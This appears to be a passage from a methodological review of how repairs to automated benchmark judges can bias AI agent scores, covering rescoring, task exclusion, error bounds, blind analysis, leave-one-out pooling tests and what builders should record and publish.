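A simpler precaution is to investigate the disagreements without letting the findings change the main result. Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a genetic test for microbes in joint fluid. They compared the panel with laboratory cultures on 1,544 samples and measured an overall sensitivity (the share of infections found) of 90.5%. Further genetic tests on the disagreements supported the panel on 76 of the 79 apparent false positives in their summary, but on only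 2 of the 20 apparent false negatives. Counting the 76 as correct would have made the panel look better, but they published the investigation and kept the original performance figures, which also appear in the approved product's instructions.

Practice still varies. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* recalculated agreement after retesting. Although 34 of the 62 disagreements remained unresolved, the new test's agreement with positive results rose to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a stricter approach, in which an independent laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the earlier results, and its findings did not alter the main analysis.

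### Patching the judge for every agent

The December regrading changed verdicts on one agent's answers but did not change the judge. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, also started from one agent's failures, but they changed the judge of ELT-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a data warehouse and transforms it into 203 specified tables. The judge compares every column with a stored answer, and a table passes only if all its columns match.

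Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in the common scaffold SWE-Agent, produced 46 correct tables according to the original verdicts. Zanoli and colleagues then examined 660 columns that had failed. They used a language model to look for the cause of each mismatch, and a data engineer checked all its reports. They attributed 218 of the mismatches (33%) to the benchmark. In 156 of these, the agent's column was right but in another form, such as a growth rate given as 0.0441 where the key had 4.41 per cent. Another 32 had ambiguous descriptions, which the team left in place because they think agents should be able to handle ambiguity.

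For the remaining 30 columns, no reasonable calculation produced the stored answer. Three engineers independently wrote their own queries for these columns, and any two agreed only 58% of the time on average. The team therefore deleted the columns instead of writing new keys. They also patched the script to accept equivalent forms. Together, these changes raised the number of correct tables to 66 and the score from 22.7% to 32.5%. The patch alone would have given 61 correct tables, and the deletions alone 50.

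To test the patch, the team ran both scripts on the same answers, leaving out the 30 deleted columns, and sorted the rest into three groups. Three engineers then labelled a sample from each group without knowing either script's results. The table shows their majority verdicts.

| Original script | Patched script | Columns | Sampled | Engineers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 1,572 | 15 | All 15 equivalent |
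| Mismatch | Match | 156 | 20 | All 20 equivalent |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | 474 | 15 | 7 equivalent, 8 not |

The three groups account for all 2,202 columns, so the patched script never rejected a column that the original accepted. Deleting columns can't make a table harder to pass either, so on these answers the whole correction could raise scores but not lower them.

Even so, all 20 sampled columns that only the patched script accepted were correct, which is good evidence that most of the 156 such columns were. The result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. There is much less evidence about columns that both scripts wrongly accepted. The engineers checked only 15 of the 1,572 columns that both accepted and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. This sample was small because the team mainly wanted to know whether the patch was right,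 and both scripts treat these columns alike.

Zanoli and colleagues state that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of the 15 sampled columns that both scripts rejected. But the engineers also called 8 of those columns not equivalent, so there should be 8 agreements. With those included, the patched script agrees with the engineers on 43 of the 50 sampled columns, not 35. The engineers, who saw only the values and the description, accepted the other 7, even though the earlier audit had blamed the agent for 442 of the 474 columns that both scripts rejected. Either the patched script still rejects many correct columns, or the engineers were too generous. If they were too generous, their approval of the 20 rescued columns is also weaker evidence that those columns are correct.

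The main advantage of changing the judge is that the correction applies to every agent. The team also tested a second agent with a simpler scaffold. Its score rose from 41 correct tables to 66 after the repair, and it went from five tables behind the agent whose failures had guided the repair to a tie. This suggests that the repair did not favor the first agent's scaffold, but both agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different model may write correct columns in forms that never appeared among the 660 mismatches, and the patched script could still reject those.

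### Looking for errors in both directions

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, looked for judges that were too lenient or too strict. In each of the benchmark's 250 tasks, an agent must find and repair security flaws in a software project without being told what they are. The judge attacks the repaired program to see whether the flaws are gone, then runs tests to confirm that the program's normal functions still work. A lenient judge might try only one attack, and so pass an agent whose repair blocks that attack but not a similar one. A strict judge might require the repair to have the same structure as the reference solution.

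During development, panels of AI judges examined repaired projects independently. They could read the code, build the program and run the official judge. When a panel and the official judge disagreed, people reviewed the case. If the official judge failed a valid repair, they replaced the check responsible with one that tested the program's behaviour. If it passed an incomplete repair, they added more attacks. If a panel objected to something that affected neither security nor function, they kept the official verdict. The panels have no part in the published scores, which come from the finished program alone.

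This procedure can reduce both r and a in the formula, whereas a review of rejections reduces only r. It works because the panel gives reviewers a reason to reread some of the passes. In the CORE-Bench review of December 2025, only a failure prompted a second look.

This review covers only disagreements, so it has the weakness of discrepant analysis. If the panel and the official judge both miss the same unguarded entry point, the case never reaches a person through this route. The builders partly made up for this by checking every task by hand against six requirements, including that the judge must reject the project's known public fix for an earlier flaw. But these checks covered the tasks and their judges, and did not include rereading a random sample of repairs that the panel and the official judge had both accepted.

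Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report how many judges they loosened and how many they tightened, or which models wrote the repairs that people reviewed. If any of those models are on the final leaderboard, the judges were changed after people had seen their repairs, although the same final judges then scored every model. The top four agents scored between 64.2% and 67.1%, a gap of about seven tasks, so a modest number of changes that suited one agent's style of repair could have altered their order.

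## Ways to test whether an intervention moved the scores

A team that has kept the agents' answers and both versions of the judge can score the answers with each version and see whether the order of two agents changes. A reader who knows only how many tasks the experts worked on can still calculate how large the effect could have been. Other tests estimate how often the finished judge, or the experts who helped build it, are wrong.

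### Rescoring the same answers

The most direct test is to run every stored answer through both the old judge and the repaired one, then list the answers whose verdicts differ. Because the models don't run again, their answers can't vary by chance, and the difference between the two scores is exactly how much the repair changed the score for those answers.

The difference may be correction, leakage or both, so someone has to read the answers whose verdicts changed, ideally without seeing either verdict or the model's name. This is far less work than rereading every answer, but it can't find mistakes that both judges make.

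*UTBoost* (2025) reports such a rescoring for two SWE-bench leaderboards, after its team added tests and replaced the parser, the program that reads the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, 169 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed turned out to be wrong, and 11 of 45 rankings changed. On SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks, 176 patches that had passed were wrong, and 18 of 44 rankings changed. Because the tests and the parser changed together, these totals don't show which change moved a given agent in the rankings. Rescoring the answers with each change separately, as Zanoli and colleagues did for their two changes to ELT-Bench, would show this.

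A larger repair moved the rankings more. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and compared the leaderboards using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with the new ones. However, the new tests were overfitted on 53 tasks. *SWE-ABS* reports results both without those tasks and with their tests corrected, so readers can check how much depends on that correction.

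Both projects looked for tests that were too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) instead examines tests that require more than the task statement does. Its worst-case rescoring counts every verdict that flipped on a suspect task as a success, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows four of the leading entries.

| Entry on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks passed | Rank | Passed if every flip counts | New rank |
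|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 1 | 437 | 3 |
| Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 1 | 434 | 4 |
| TRAE with Doubao Seed Code | 394 | 3 | 439 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 6 | 438 | 2 |

The order changes completely, but the new first and fourth places are only five tasks apart. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of entries near the top of this leaderboard and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. To see why, suppose there are 40 tasks that only one of two equally good agents solves. Each of these tasks is like a coin toss, so one agent will finish at least two tasks ahead 87% of the time. Because a repair can swap two equally good agents, the change in each score and in the gap between them is more informative than the change in rank.

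### Leaving out the touched tasks

Sometimes there is no usable old judge to compare with. In InteractBench, for example, the drafts that experts repaired had never been good enough to score anything. In such cases, the team can recompute every score without the tasks that experts worked on and see whether the comparisons between models still hold.

Tasks where an expert intervened are probably unusual, since ordinary ones are easier to judge, so all the models may do worse on them. A model's result is suspicious only if it departs from this pattern. If most models score 10 points lower on these tasks than on the rest and one scores 15 points higher, someone should read that model's passing answers. The model may, for example, be unusually good at problems with many valid answers, in which case leaving the tasks out would hide a real strength.

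If experts intervened on only a few tasks, the test detects only large distortions. A score of about 50% on 31 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points when the model attempts each task once, so a difference of 18 points could be due to chance. Li and colleagues identify only one of their 31 repaired tasks, so readers can't run this test on their results, though they can still use the number of repaired tasks.

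### Bounding the effect from a count

If experts touched k of a benchmark's N tasks, and the score is a plain average in which each task counts between 0 and 1, the touched tasks contribute between 0 and k/N to any model's score. Whatever the judges decided on those tasks, therefore:

**largest change in one score = k/N**

**largest change in the gap between two models = 2k/N**

The limit for a gap between two models is twice the limit for a single score, because one model could gain on every touched task while the other loses on every one. InteractBench had 31 touched tasks out of 322, so the limits are 9.6 points for a single score and 19.3 for a gap. The table applies these limits to InteractBench's four highest-scoring models. These models are now old, but their scores illustrate the arithmetic.

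| Order in InteractBench | Scores | Gap in points | Does the order hold whatever the 31 verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview above GPT-5.2 | 0.554, 0.542 | 1.2 | No |
| GPT-5.2 above DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.542, 0.332 | 21.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking above Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.332, 0.305 | 2.7 | No |

Even if every verdict on the 31 tasks had wrongly favoured GPT-5.2 over DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, GPT-5.2 would still lead by nearly 2 points. Whether GPT-5.2 ranks above or below Gemini-3-Pro-Preview could depend on as few as two or three tasks. In the full ranking of 16 configurations, only one of the 15 gaps between neighbours, at 21 points, is larger than wrong verdicts on the 31 tasks could produce.

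These are extreme cases, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Other facts sometimes narrow the range. If a repair could only turn fails into passes, it can change a gap by at most k/N, because neither model can lose points. A model also can't have gained more points than it scored. Qwen3-14B solved 5.8% of the problems, so the repairs can't have raised its score by 9.6 points.

The limits are wider for subsets of a benchmark. If all 31 repairs were among the 75 InteractBench problems labelled hard, a model's score on them could have moved by 41 points. The repair count also covers only the experts' work, so it places no limit on errors in model-drafted judges that no expert repaired.

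The formula fails for scores that aren't plain averages. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) describes SWE-fficiency, which measures how much an agent speeds up 498 programs relative to a reference solution. The benchmark combines the results with a harmonic mean, the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals, and counts any result below 0.001 as 0.001. An agent that exactly matches the reference on every task scores 498/498 = 1. If one result drops to 0.001, its reciprocal is 1,000 and the score becomes 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Repairing a single judge could therefore triple the score, although k/N is only 0.2%.

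### Comparing verdicts with an official judge

If a problem has an official judge, researchers can check a benchmark's verdicts against it. Li and colleagues did this by submitting up to five model-written programs per problem to the contest sites.

Five agreements on one problem are weak evidence. If the local judge disagrees with the official one on a share d of programs, it will agree on n randomly chosen programs with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest disagreement rate that n agreements leave plausible at 95% confidence:

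**d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For n = 5, d is 45%, so a judge that is wrong on nearly half of the programs would still pass this check one time in twenty.

Pooling the results across problems gives much lower limits, but they depend on how errors cluster. A fault in one judge often affects many programs for the same problem, so the five comparisons for that problem may amount to only one independent observation. The table shows the limits when the five comparisons count as five observations and when they count as one, assuming that the audit covered five programs for every problem and found no disagreements. Li and colleagues report neither total.

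| Programs that agreed | Limit if errors are independent | Limit if all five on a problem agree or disagree together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on one problem | 45% | 95% |
| 155 on the 31 repaired problems | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| 1,610 on all 322 problems | 0.19% | 0.93% |

A pooled limit applies to the average over the problems, not to each one. For example, a judge that is wrong on 10% of the programs for its problem still has a 59% chance of agreeing on all five. The middle row matters most for judging the experts' work, because agreement on the other 291 problems is no evidence about the 31 repairs.

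The calculation also assumes that the audited programs are a random sample of those in the benchmark. Averaged over the 16 configurations, only 19% of programs passed, so a random sample of five per problem would contain about one pass on average. The whole audit would then test for false acceptances on only about 300 programs. A team that is more worried about false acceptances than false rejections should submit more of the passes and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If the official tests are too weak, a local judge that agrees with them will accept the same incorrect programs.

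### Why the verification pool can't supply the error rate

InteractBench accepted a draft judge only if it matched the official verdicts on all 30 human submissions for its problem. Agreement on those submissions is therefore 100% by construction, even for a flawed judge that was accepted. They can't serve as a larger alternative to an audit of five programs.

Suppose half of all draft judges are perfect and the other half wrongly fail 10% of correct programs. Every perfect judge will pass all 15 accepted submissions in the pool, but so will 21% of the flawed ones. About 17% of the judges that pass all 15 are therefore flawed, even though their measured error rate on the pool is zero.

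The same effect inflates leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) randomly split each benchmark's tasks 200 times to measure how far a leading entry's score overstated its performance on tasks not used to choose it. On SWE-bench Verified, the top entry's score was about 2 points too high on average, because an entry comes first partly through ability and partly through luck. A draft judge that passes its pool has also been selected on its results, so its error rate must be measured on answers not used to choose or repair it.

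According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), particle physicists who tune an analysis on an early part of their data must leave that part out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind.

### Freezing the judge and hiding the verdicts

Nukrai, Alon and colleagues applied the rule to a judge in *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build 32 web applications and extend each through a series of requests. The judge is a language model that operates the finished application in a browser and scores each test as a fail (0), a partial success (0.5) or a pass (1). Engineers inspected about 200 test runs and rewrote tests that the judge couldn't carry out, such as those involving dragging items or moving sliders. The team measured the judge's accuracy only after these revisions, on 300 randomly selected runs. The annotators saw the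 request, the test, the screenshots and the judge's actions, but not its verdict.

| People's score | Judge: 0 | Judge: 0.5 | Judge: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 204 |

The judge gave exactly the same score as the annotators on 263 runs (87.7%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. The *signed error*, the judge's score minus the human score averaged over all runs, is more useful for detecting inflated or depressed scores. It was +0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.004 to +0.051), so the judge may be slightly lenient on average or not lenient at all.

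An average error near zero can hide errors that matter for comparisons. The judge gave runs that people scored 0 an average of 0.17, and runs that they scored 1 an average of 0.97. The overall error is small mainly because 212 of the 300 runs were passes. With the same error rates, an agent that truly passes 90% of its tests and fails the rest would score about 1 point too low, and one that passes 50% would score about 7 points too high. The true gap of 40 points between them would shrink to 32.

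The judge's error also varied with the type of test. On integration tests, which check that a new feature works with an earlier one, the error was +0.050, with an interval that excludes zero. Human scores averaged 0.720 on these tests and 0.775 on tests of new features, while the judge's scores averaged 0.770 on both. Because the judge scored integration tests leniently, its scores in this sample did not show that those tests were harder.

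Nukrai and colleagues also kept the 39 of 300 runs that were hardest to label, where the screenshots weren't enough and the annotators had to open the application. The judge agreed with the annotators on only 38.5% of these runs, compared with 95% of the others. Dropping the 39 runs would therefore have raised the judge's overall agreement to 95%.

The sample is too small to show whether the judge favours a particular model, because 300 runs spread over 14 models leave about 21 for each. The team tested for favouritism by rescoring the same work with three judges from other vendors. Each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 possible pairs among eight agents, and the agents in those pairs were nearly tied. Some gaps did change in size. For example, Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 on the benchmark's main score was 0.010 with the usual judge and 0.065 with GPT 5.6 Terra.

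If this validation exposes a fault and the builders repair the judge, the 300 runs become part of the verification pool, and the repaired judge needs to be validated on new runs.

### What physicists do about stopping too early

Freezing also sets an end point for repairs. Without one, a team may keep looking for faults while the results seem odd and stop once they look right. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same habit among physicists, who search for bugs when a result disagrees with theory and stop when it agrees. Even if every bug they fix is real, this biases the result because the bugs they would have found by searching longer remain.

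Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this *stopping bias*. A classic possible example they give is the speed of light, for which four measurements from the 1930s agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second away from the later, more accurate value. They also found that measurements of four particle properties tended to lie closer to the average published beforehand than to the modern value. They note that neither case proves bias, since shared methods could have caused shared errors.

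The remedy is *blind analysis*, in which the researchers don't see the result until they have settled the method. In a 1932 measurement of the electron, Frank Dunnington asked his machinist to set an angle in the apparatus close to 340 degrees but not exactly there. He could complete every correction without being able to calculate the answer, and measured the angle only at the end. The KTeV experiment later did this in software. Its program displayed

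**hidden value = ±(true value) + C**

where a random number generator chose both the sign and the constant C. The team could see that a correction changed the result, but not whether it moved it up or down.

A benchmark team could copy this by giving the models random code names and hiding all totals until the freeze. The experts would still see the disputed answers but not which model was leading. However, Klein and Roodman warn that none of their techniques works when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time, which is how experts regrade answers. An expert may also recognise a model's style. Blinding removes only the bias that comes from knowing the result, so the judge may still be bad for other reasons.

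Blinding also doesn't oblige anyone to publish a known error. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the unwritten rule that nothing changes after unblinding unless people would think the team stupid not to change it. Its example is a dark matter search in which every candidate appears at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

### Testing the experts on known answers

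Most of these tests assume that the human verdict is correct. A team can check this by mixing answers of known quality into those the experts review. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, did this in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know where any patch came from, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

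Without this check, readers would have blamed the agents for some of the reviewers' strictness. The agents' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their automated test scores. METR then divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% rate became 50%. This reduced the average difference to 24.2 points.

The division is a special case of the observed-score formula. If reviewers wrongly reject a share r of good patches and wrongly accept a share a of bad ones, then

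**true rate = (acceptance rate − a) / (1 − r − a)**

If reviewers reject 32% of good patches and accept no bad ones, a 34% acceptance rate means that 50% of the patches are good. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the true share is 41%. METR's reference patches are all known to be good, so they show only how often reviewers reject good patches. Experts who regrade a benchmark should therefore grade known wrong answers as well as known right ones.

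The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would correct the same 34% to anywhere from 63% down to about 43%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally strict with good patches from people and from agents, which may not hold if they recognise fixes their project once accepted.

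The maintainers may have rejected many of the patches for reasons other than whether the code worked, because they were deciding whether to merge a patch and could reject it for poor style. They rated about 85% of the reference patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. An expert who repairs a judge needs to decide only whether an answer meets the task statement, so the known answers should test that decision.

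METR also checked whether the automated tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found valid ones for only one task. This is encouraging, but the sample is compatible with false rejections in up to 19% of tasks.

### Removing one contributor and rebuilding

The last test, which comes from research on search engines, checks whether a model gained from helping to build the judge. To compare search engines, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents for each query. So people read only the documents that the participating systems rank highest and count the rest as irrelevant, a method called *pooling*. A new system that finds relevant documents nobody has read gets no credit for them.

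Zobel devised a test for this bias in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), and Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues describe it in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (2007). For each participating system in turn, researchers delete the relevant documents that it alone contributed and rescore it as if it had never taken part. In two early collections, the scores changed by 0.5% and 2.2% on average, less than the effect of using different human assessors.

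A low average change in scores can hide a large change for one system. In a later collection, about 405 relevant documents were contributed by one system alone, and its score fell from 0.266 to 0.202 without them. Systems from the same team also tend to find the same documents, so removing one system's contributions changes little. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) therefore recommends removing a whole team's contributions at once.

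The contributors to a benchmark's judges are the models that drafted them and the models whose answers prompted repairs. To test the effect of the repairs, the team undoes every repair that only one model's answers prompted, then rescores all the models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview drafted InteractBench's judges, so its team would rebuild them without GPT-5.2 and rescore every model, then do the same without Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. If GPT-5.2 falls relative to the others when the judges are built without it, its role in drafting probably helped its score. The team should also rebuild the judges once with both models to see how much the scores change by chance, because drafts vary and the two models are only 1.2 points apart. The experts' work is harder to repeat, since they can't forget the faults they have already found.

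This test misses any fault that no contributor exposes, and Buckley and colleagues warn that it detects nothing if all the participants are alike. In the earlier example with ten wrong answer keys, leaving out the pilot model would undo the six corrections it prompted and lower each model's score by 6 points. The pilot's unfair 4-point lead would remain, because it comes from the four keys that nobody corrected.

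Finding those requires answers from outside. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, ran three modern neural systems and two conventional ones on a collection from 1999. Assessors read 3,842 previously unjudged documents from these and some older systems, without knowing which system had found which document, and judged 158 relevant. The researchers then ranked 134 sets of results using the old judgments and again using the expanded ones, and only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of result sets changed order.

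The old judgments held up, but the collection was unusually thorough. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) simulated pools built only from traditional systems and found that evaluations based on these pools could be unfair to neural systems. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) also reports results that varied by dataset. Removing one family of systems at a time reversed the order of ten pairs of systems in one dataset, eight in another, one in a third and none in a fourth. Judging each new system's unread documents as it joined corrected all 19 reversals.

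A benchmark team could likewise have people read a sample of each new model's answers, including both passes and fails, and rescore every earlier model whenever this leads to a repair.

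## What to record and publish about an intervention

Most tests for the effect of an intervention depend on information that only the benchmark's builders have. A reader can't exclude the tasks an intervention touched without knowing which they are, and nobody can rescore old answers unless the builders kept those answers and both versions of the judge. Builders can supply this information by writing a short record of each change as they make it and publishing the records with the scores.

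### What the record should contain

Each field should help a reader check for at least one kind of leakage.

| Field | What to enter | Leakage it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The identifier used in the results files | A lead that comes mostly from the touched tasks |
| Trigger | The answer, test or complaint that revealed the fault | A search for faults that started from one model's failures |
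| Answers seen | Every model and person whose answers the expert had read | Regrading in favour of a known model, or a repair that suits one model's style |
| Draft author | The person or model that wrote the faulty code | A misreading that the judge shares with a tested model |
| Dates | The repair, the freeze and the first scored run | Repairs that stopped once the results looked right |
| Code change | The judge, test generator and tests before and after | Messages or replies that help the model, or exceptions that fit only known answers |
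| Verdicts | How many answers went from fail to pass, and from pass to fail | A review that looked for errors in only one direction |
| Reviewer | Who checked the repair, and what they could see | One expert's preferred reading of a vague task |
| Judge version | The exact version behind each published score | Comparisons between scores from different judges |
| Scores | Every model's score under both versions | A repair that favours one model |

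The trigger field should also record whether the judge contradicted the task statement or the statement allowed two readings. Anyone can check the repair of a contradiction against the statement, but when there are two readings the expert has to choose one, and that choice may suit some models better than others.

The record of which answers the experts saw should include those from pilot runs. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends looking at outliers in pilot experiments, such as easy tasks that every agent fails, because such tasks may be impossible. This is good advice, but any resulting repair is post-hoc for the pilot models.

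Reviewers can also be shown the correct answers by accident. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask their users unnecessary questions. A rule-based program decided when a supervisor would have stepped in, and two people checked its decisions. In one check, the episode names ended in a code that revealed the correct answer. The first author, who was one of the two checkers, reported not having noticed. The team disclosed the mistake anyway and used neutral names in every later check.

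They were equally open about a fault in the program that ran the agents. With one model, the program failed to stop at the end of a reply, so "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user" and the parser misread it. This made the unmodified model look worse than it was, and so made the team's modifications look better. They fixed the fault and disclosed that, when they audited it, they already knew which way it pushed the results. Readers need this information about any repair, whichever side it helps.

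Dates are less useful if only the builders can vouch for them. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each result, but only in their own notes, and they admit that "the reader has only our word that they came first". When a team announces a freeze date along with its scores, readers also have only the team's word for it.

The version field needs care when the judge is a language model hosted by another company. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about company finances and share prices, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and published its dated identifier. Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues warn that a provider may change how it runs a hosted model without changing its identifier, so they also include the tested models' answers and the judge's outputs in the release. Anyone can then see what the judge decided at the time, even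 if it would decide differently today.

### A record for problem 1847E

The judge for Codeforces problem 1847E wrongly rejected the answer "! -1", and its repair is one of the better-documented interventions. The table shows how much of a record a reader could fill in from the InteractBench paper by Li and colleagues.

| Field | What the paper gives | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Task | cf1847E | — |
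| Trigger | The draft kept failing validation and reached the limit of three rounds | Which programs it misjudged |
| Cause | The code treated any triangle as proof that the array was unique | — |
| Answers seen | In general, human submissions and mutants | What the expert read for this task |
| Draft author | GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Which of the two |
| Dates | — | The repair, the freeze and the first scored run |
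| Code change | The ambiguity check before and after | Any change to the rest of the interactor or to the test generator |
| Verdicts | "! -1" on ambiguous arrays went from rejected to accepted, and on identifiable arrays it stayed rejected | How many programs changed verdict |
| Reviewer | Experienced competitive programmers | How many, and whether a second person checked the repair |
| Validation | A search of all arrays of three to nine numbers | — |
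| Judge version | — | A version number for the draft and for the repair |
| Scores | — | Every model's score under each version |

A record needs an identifier in its task field because the same problem can appear under different titles. Li and colleagues head the problem "Made in Heaven", after a character in the statement, while its title on Codeforces is "Triangle Platinum?". The identifier cf1847E makes clear which problem is meant.

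The cause is less clear in the paper than in the table. Li and colleagues first call the case a "statement ambiguity" but then blame an unjustified assumption in the code. The second description is right, because the statement plainly allows "! -1" whenever the replies can't determine the array, so the expert didn't have to choose between two readings.

The record should also include a count of the verdicts that changed. According to the paper, the old judge rejected "! -1" on ambiguous arrays. A count would have shown that its published code accepts that answer for 72 of the 2,139 ambiguous arrays in the search, all of them with three or four numbers.

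Two of the blanks matter because both drafting models were also tested. A reader who knew which model had written the faulty check could look for the same mistake in that model's solutions. The prompt for making the mutants was also one of those given to the drafting models, so an expert who read the failed runs may have read code that a tested model had altered. This is much less worrying than reading the model's answers to the benchmark, but a reader wouldn't know from the phrase "human submissions and mutants" that it was possible.

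The missing scores matter little for one task, because a single task can move a model's score by at most 0.3 points. Li and colleagues could still supply them, since they generated 160 programs for this task and have both versions of the check. Together, the 31 repaired tasks could move a score by up to 9.6 points. Readers can't calculate a tighter limit without a list of those tasks, and neither the paper's account of the repairs nor Hugging Face's description of the dataset includes one.

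Each task in the release comes with a card of ten fields, including the problem statement, time limit, tests, interactor and difficulty, but no field records the judge's version or changes made by experts. A single yes-or-no field for expert repair would be enough for readers to recompute the scores without the repaired tasks.

The dataset's file history doesn't show what the expert changed either. In June 2026 it had two entries, one that set up the folder and one in which Li and colleagues uploaded all the data. It starts with the finished judges, so a reader can't compare them with the drafts. Builders who want to show their repairs could save the draft first and then the expert's version as a separate change.

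Later changes should be easier to follow, because Li and colleagues plan to release a new snapshot of the benchmark every six months. They also publish a checksum for each data file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. Readers can use it to confirm that they have the same judges as everyone else. However, one file holds all 298 problems that aren't from the IOI, so a new checksum would show that the file had changed but not which problem was affected. A separate checksum for each judge would show which judge had changed.

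### Which reviews could change the judge

Zhu and colleagues found limitations in how all ten benchmarks they assessed reported results. Reporting is the third part of their checklist, and it matters most when a benchmark can't meet one of the other requirements, because readers then need help interpreting the scores. The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, so a benchmark could lose a point for a gap unrelated to changes to its judge. The finding therefore doesn't show how many of the ten failed to disclose a repair.

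Agrawal and colleagues offer a good model for recording which human work could have affected a benchmark or its judge. They divide the human work on FinTradeBench into four stages and state that only the last came too late to affect either.

| Stage | What people reviewed | What they could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and calibration | 150 expert-written questions and models' answers to them | The questions and the judge's instructions | Judge and experts differed by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale |
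| Screening | 1,400 generated answers | The benchmark's stored answers | 42 answers regenerated |
| Audit | 403 questions chosen for the main evaluation | Which questions count | 3 questions removed |
| Validation | 48 anonymous answers | Nothing | Judge and reviewer differed by 0.27 points |

A reader can see that the agreement figure to trust is 0.27, because it comes from answers the team set aside for testing, while the 0.40 comes from answers the team used to adjust the judge. The reviewer in the validation stage didn't know which model had written an answer or what score the judge had given. This reviewer preferred one answer to the other in 15 of 24 pairs, and the judge agreed on all 15. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with disagreement on up to 18% of such pairs, and it is based on one person's preferences.

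The table would be more useful with dates. Agrawal and colleagues write in one place that they froze the judge "after all automated evaluation". If they mean this literally, the models already had scores when the freeze began. The freeze then guarantees that the validation didn't influence the judge, but earlier scores could have. The team may not have changed the judge after scoring began, and the dates of its last change and the first scored run would show whether they did.

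The record should also name the models whose answers the experts read during calibration. The team adjusted the judge using models' answers to the expert-written questions, and 147 of those questions are among the 400 in the final evaluation. If a model used in calibration was also scored, the judge may suit its style better than a new model's.

Dates matter for the audit too. The team had results for all 403 questions as well as for the final 400, so the reviewer may have removed the last three post hoc, after the models had run. Agrawal and colleagues handled this in the best way available: they named the three questions and published the results with and without them. Most of their comparisons didn't change, because the three questions had no valid results in them. In the one comparison that did change, between two systems for analysing share prices, the gap grew from 1.077 to 1.091 points.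 The removal therefore hardly affected the results, whatever the reviewer knew at the time.

### Publishing the figures from before a correction

Zavattari and colleagues did the same for a correction to human verdicts. One of their annotators judged 60 episodes without knowing the program's verdicts and mistakenly pressed "n" instead of "y" in three of them. The team corrected these slips, recorded the changes and reported Cohen's kappa both before the correction (0.791) and after it (0.921).

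With both figures, a reader can work out that the annotator and the program probably agreed on 55 of the 60 episodes before the correction and on 58 after it. That would mean all three corrections turned a disagreement into an agreement. This could be chance, but it would also happen if someone had rechecked only the disagreements, in which case any annotation error that matched the program's verdict would have stayed in the data. The record should therefore also state how the team found the errors.

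A before-and-after comparison has to cover the result that readers care about. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on *AGC-Bench*, which combines 67 text-based tests of creativity. Before the release, they removed 32 results, each for one model on one test, because the outputs were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. They published those results and showed that their main statistical findings were the same to two decimal places with or without them.

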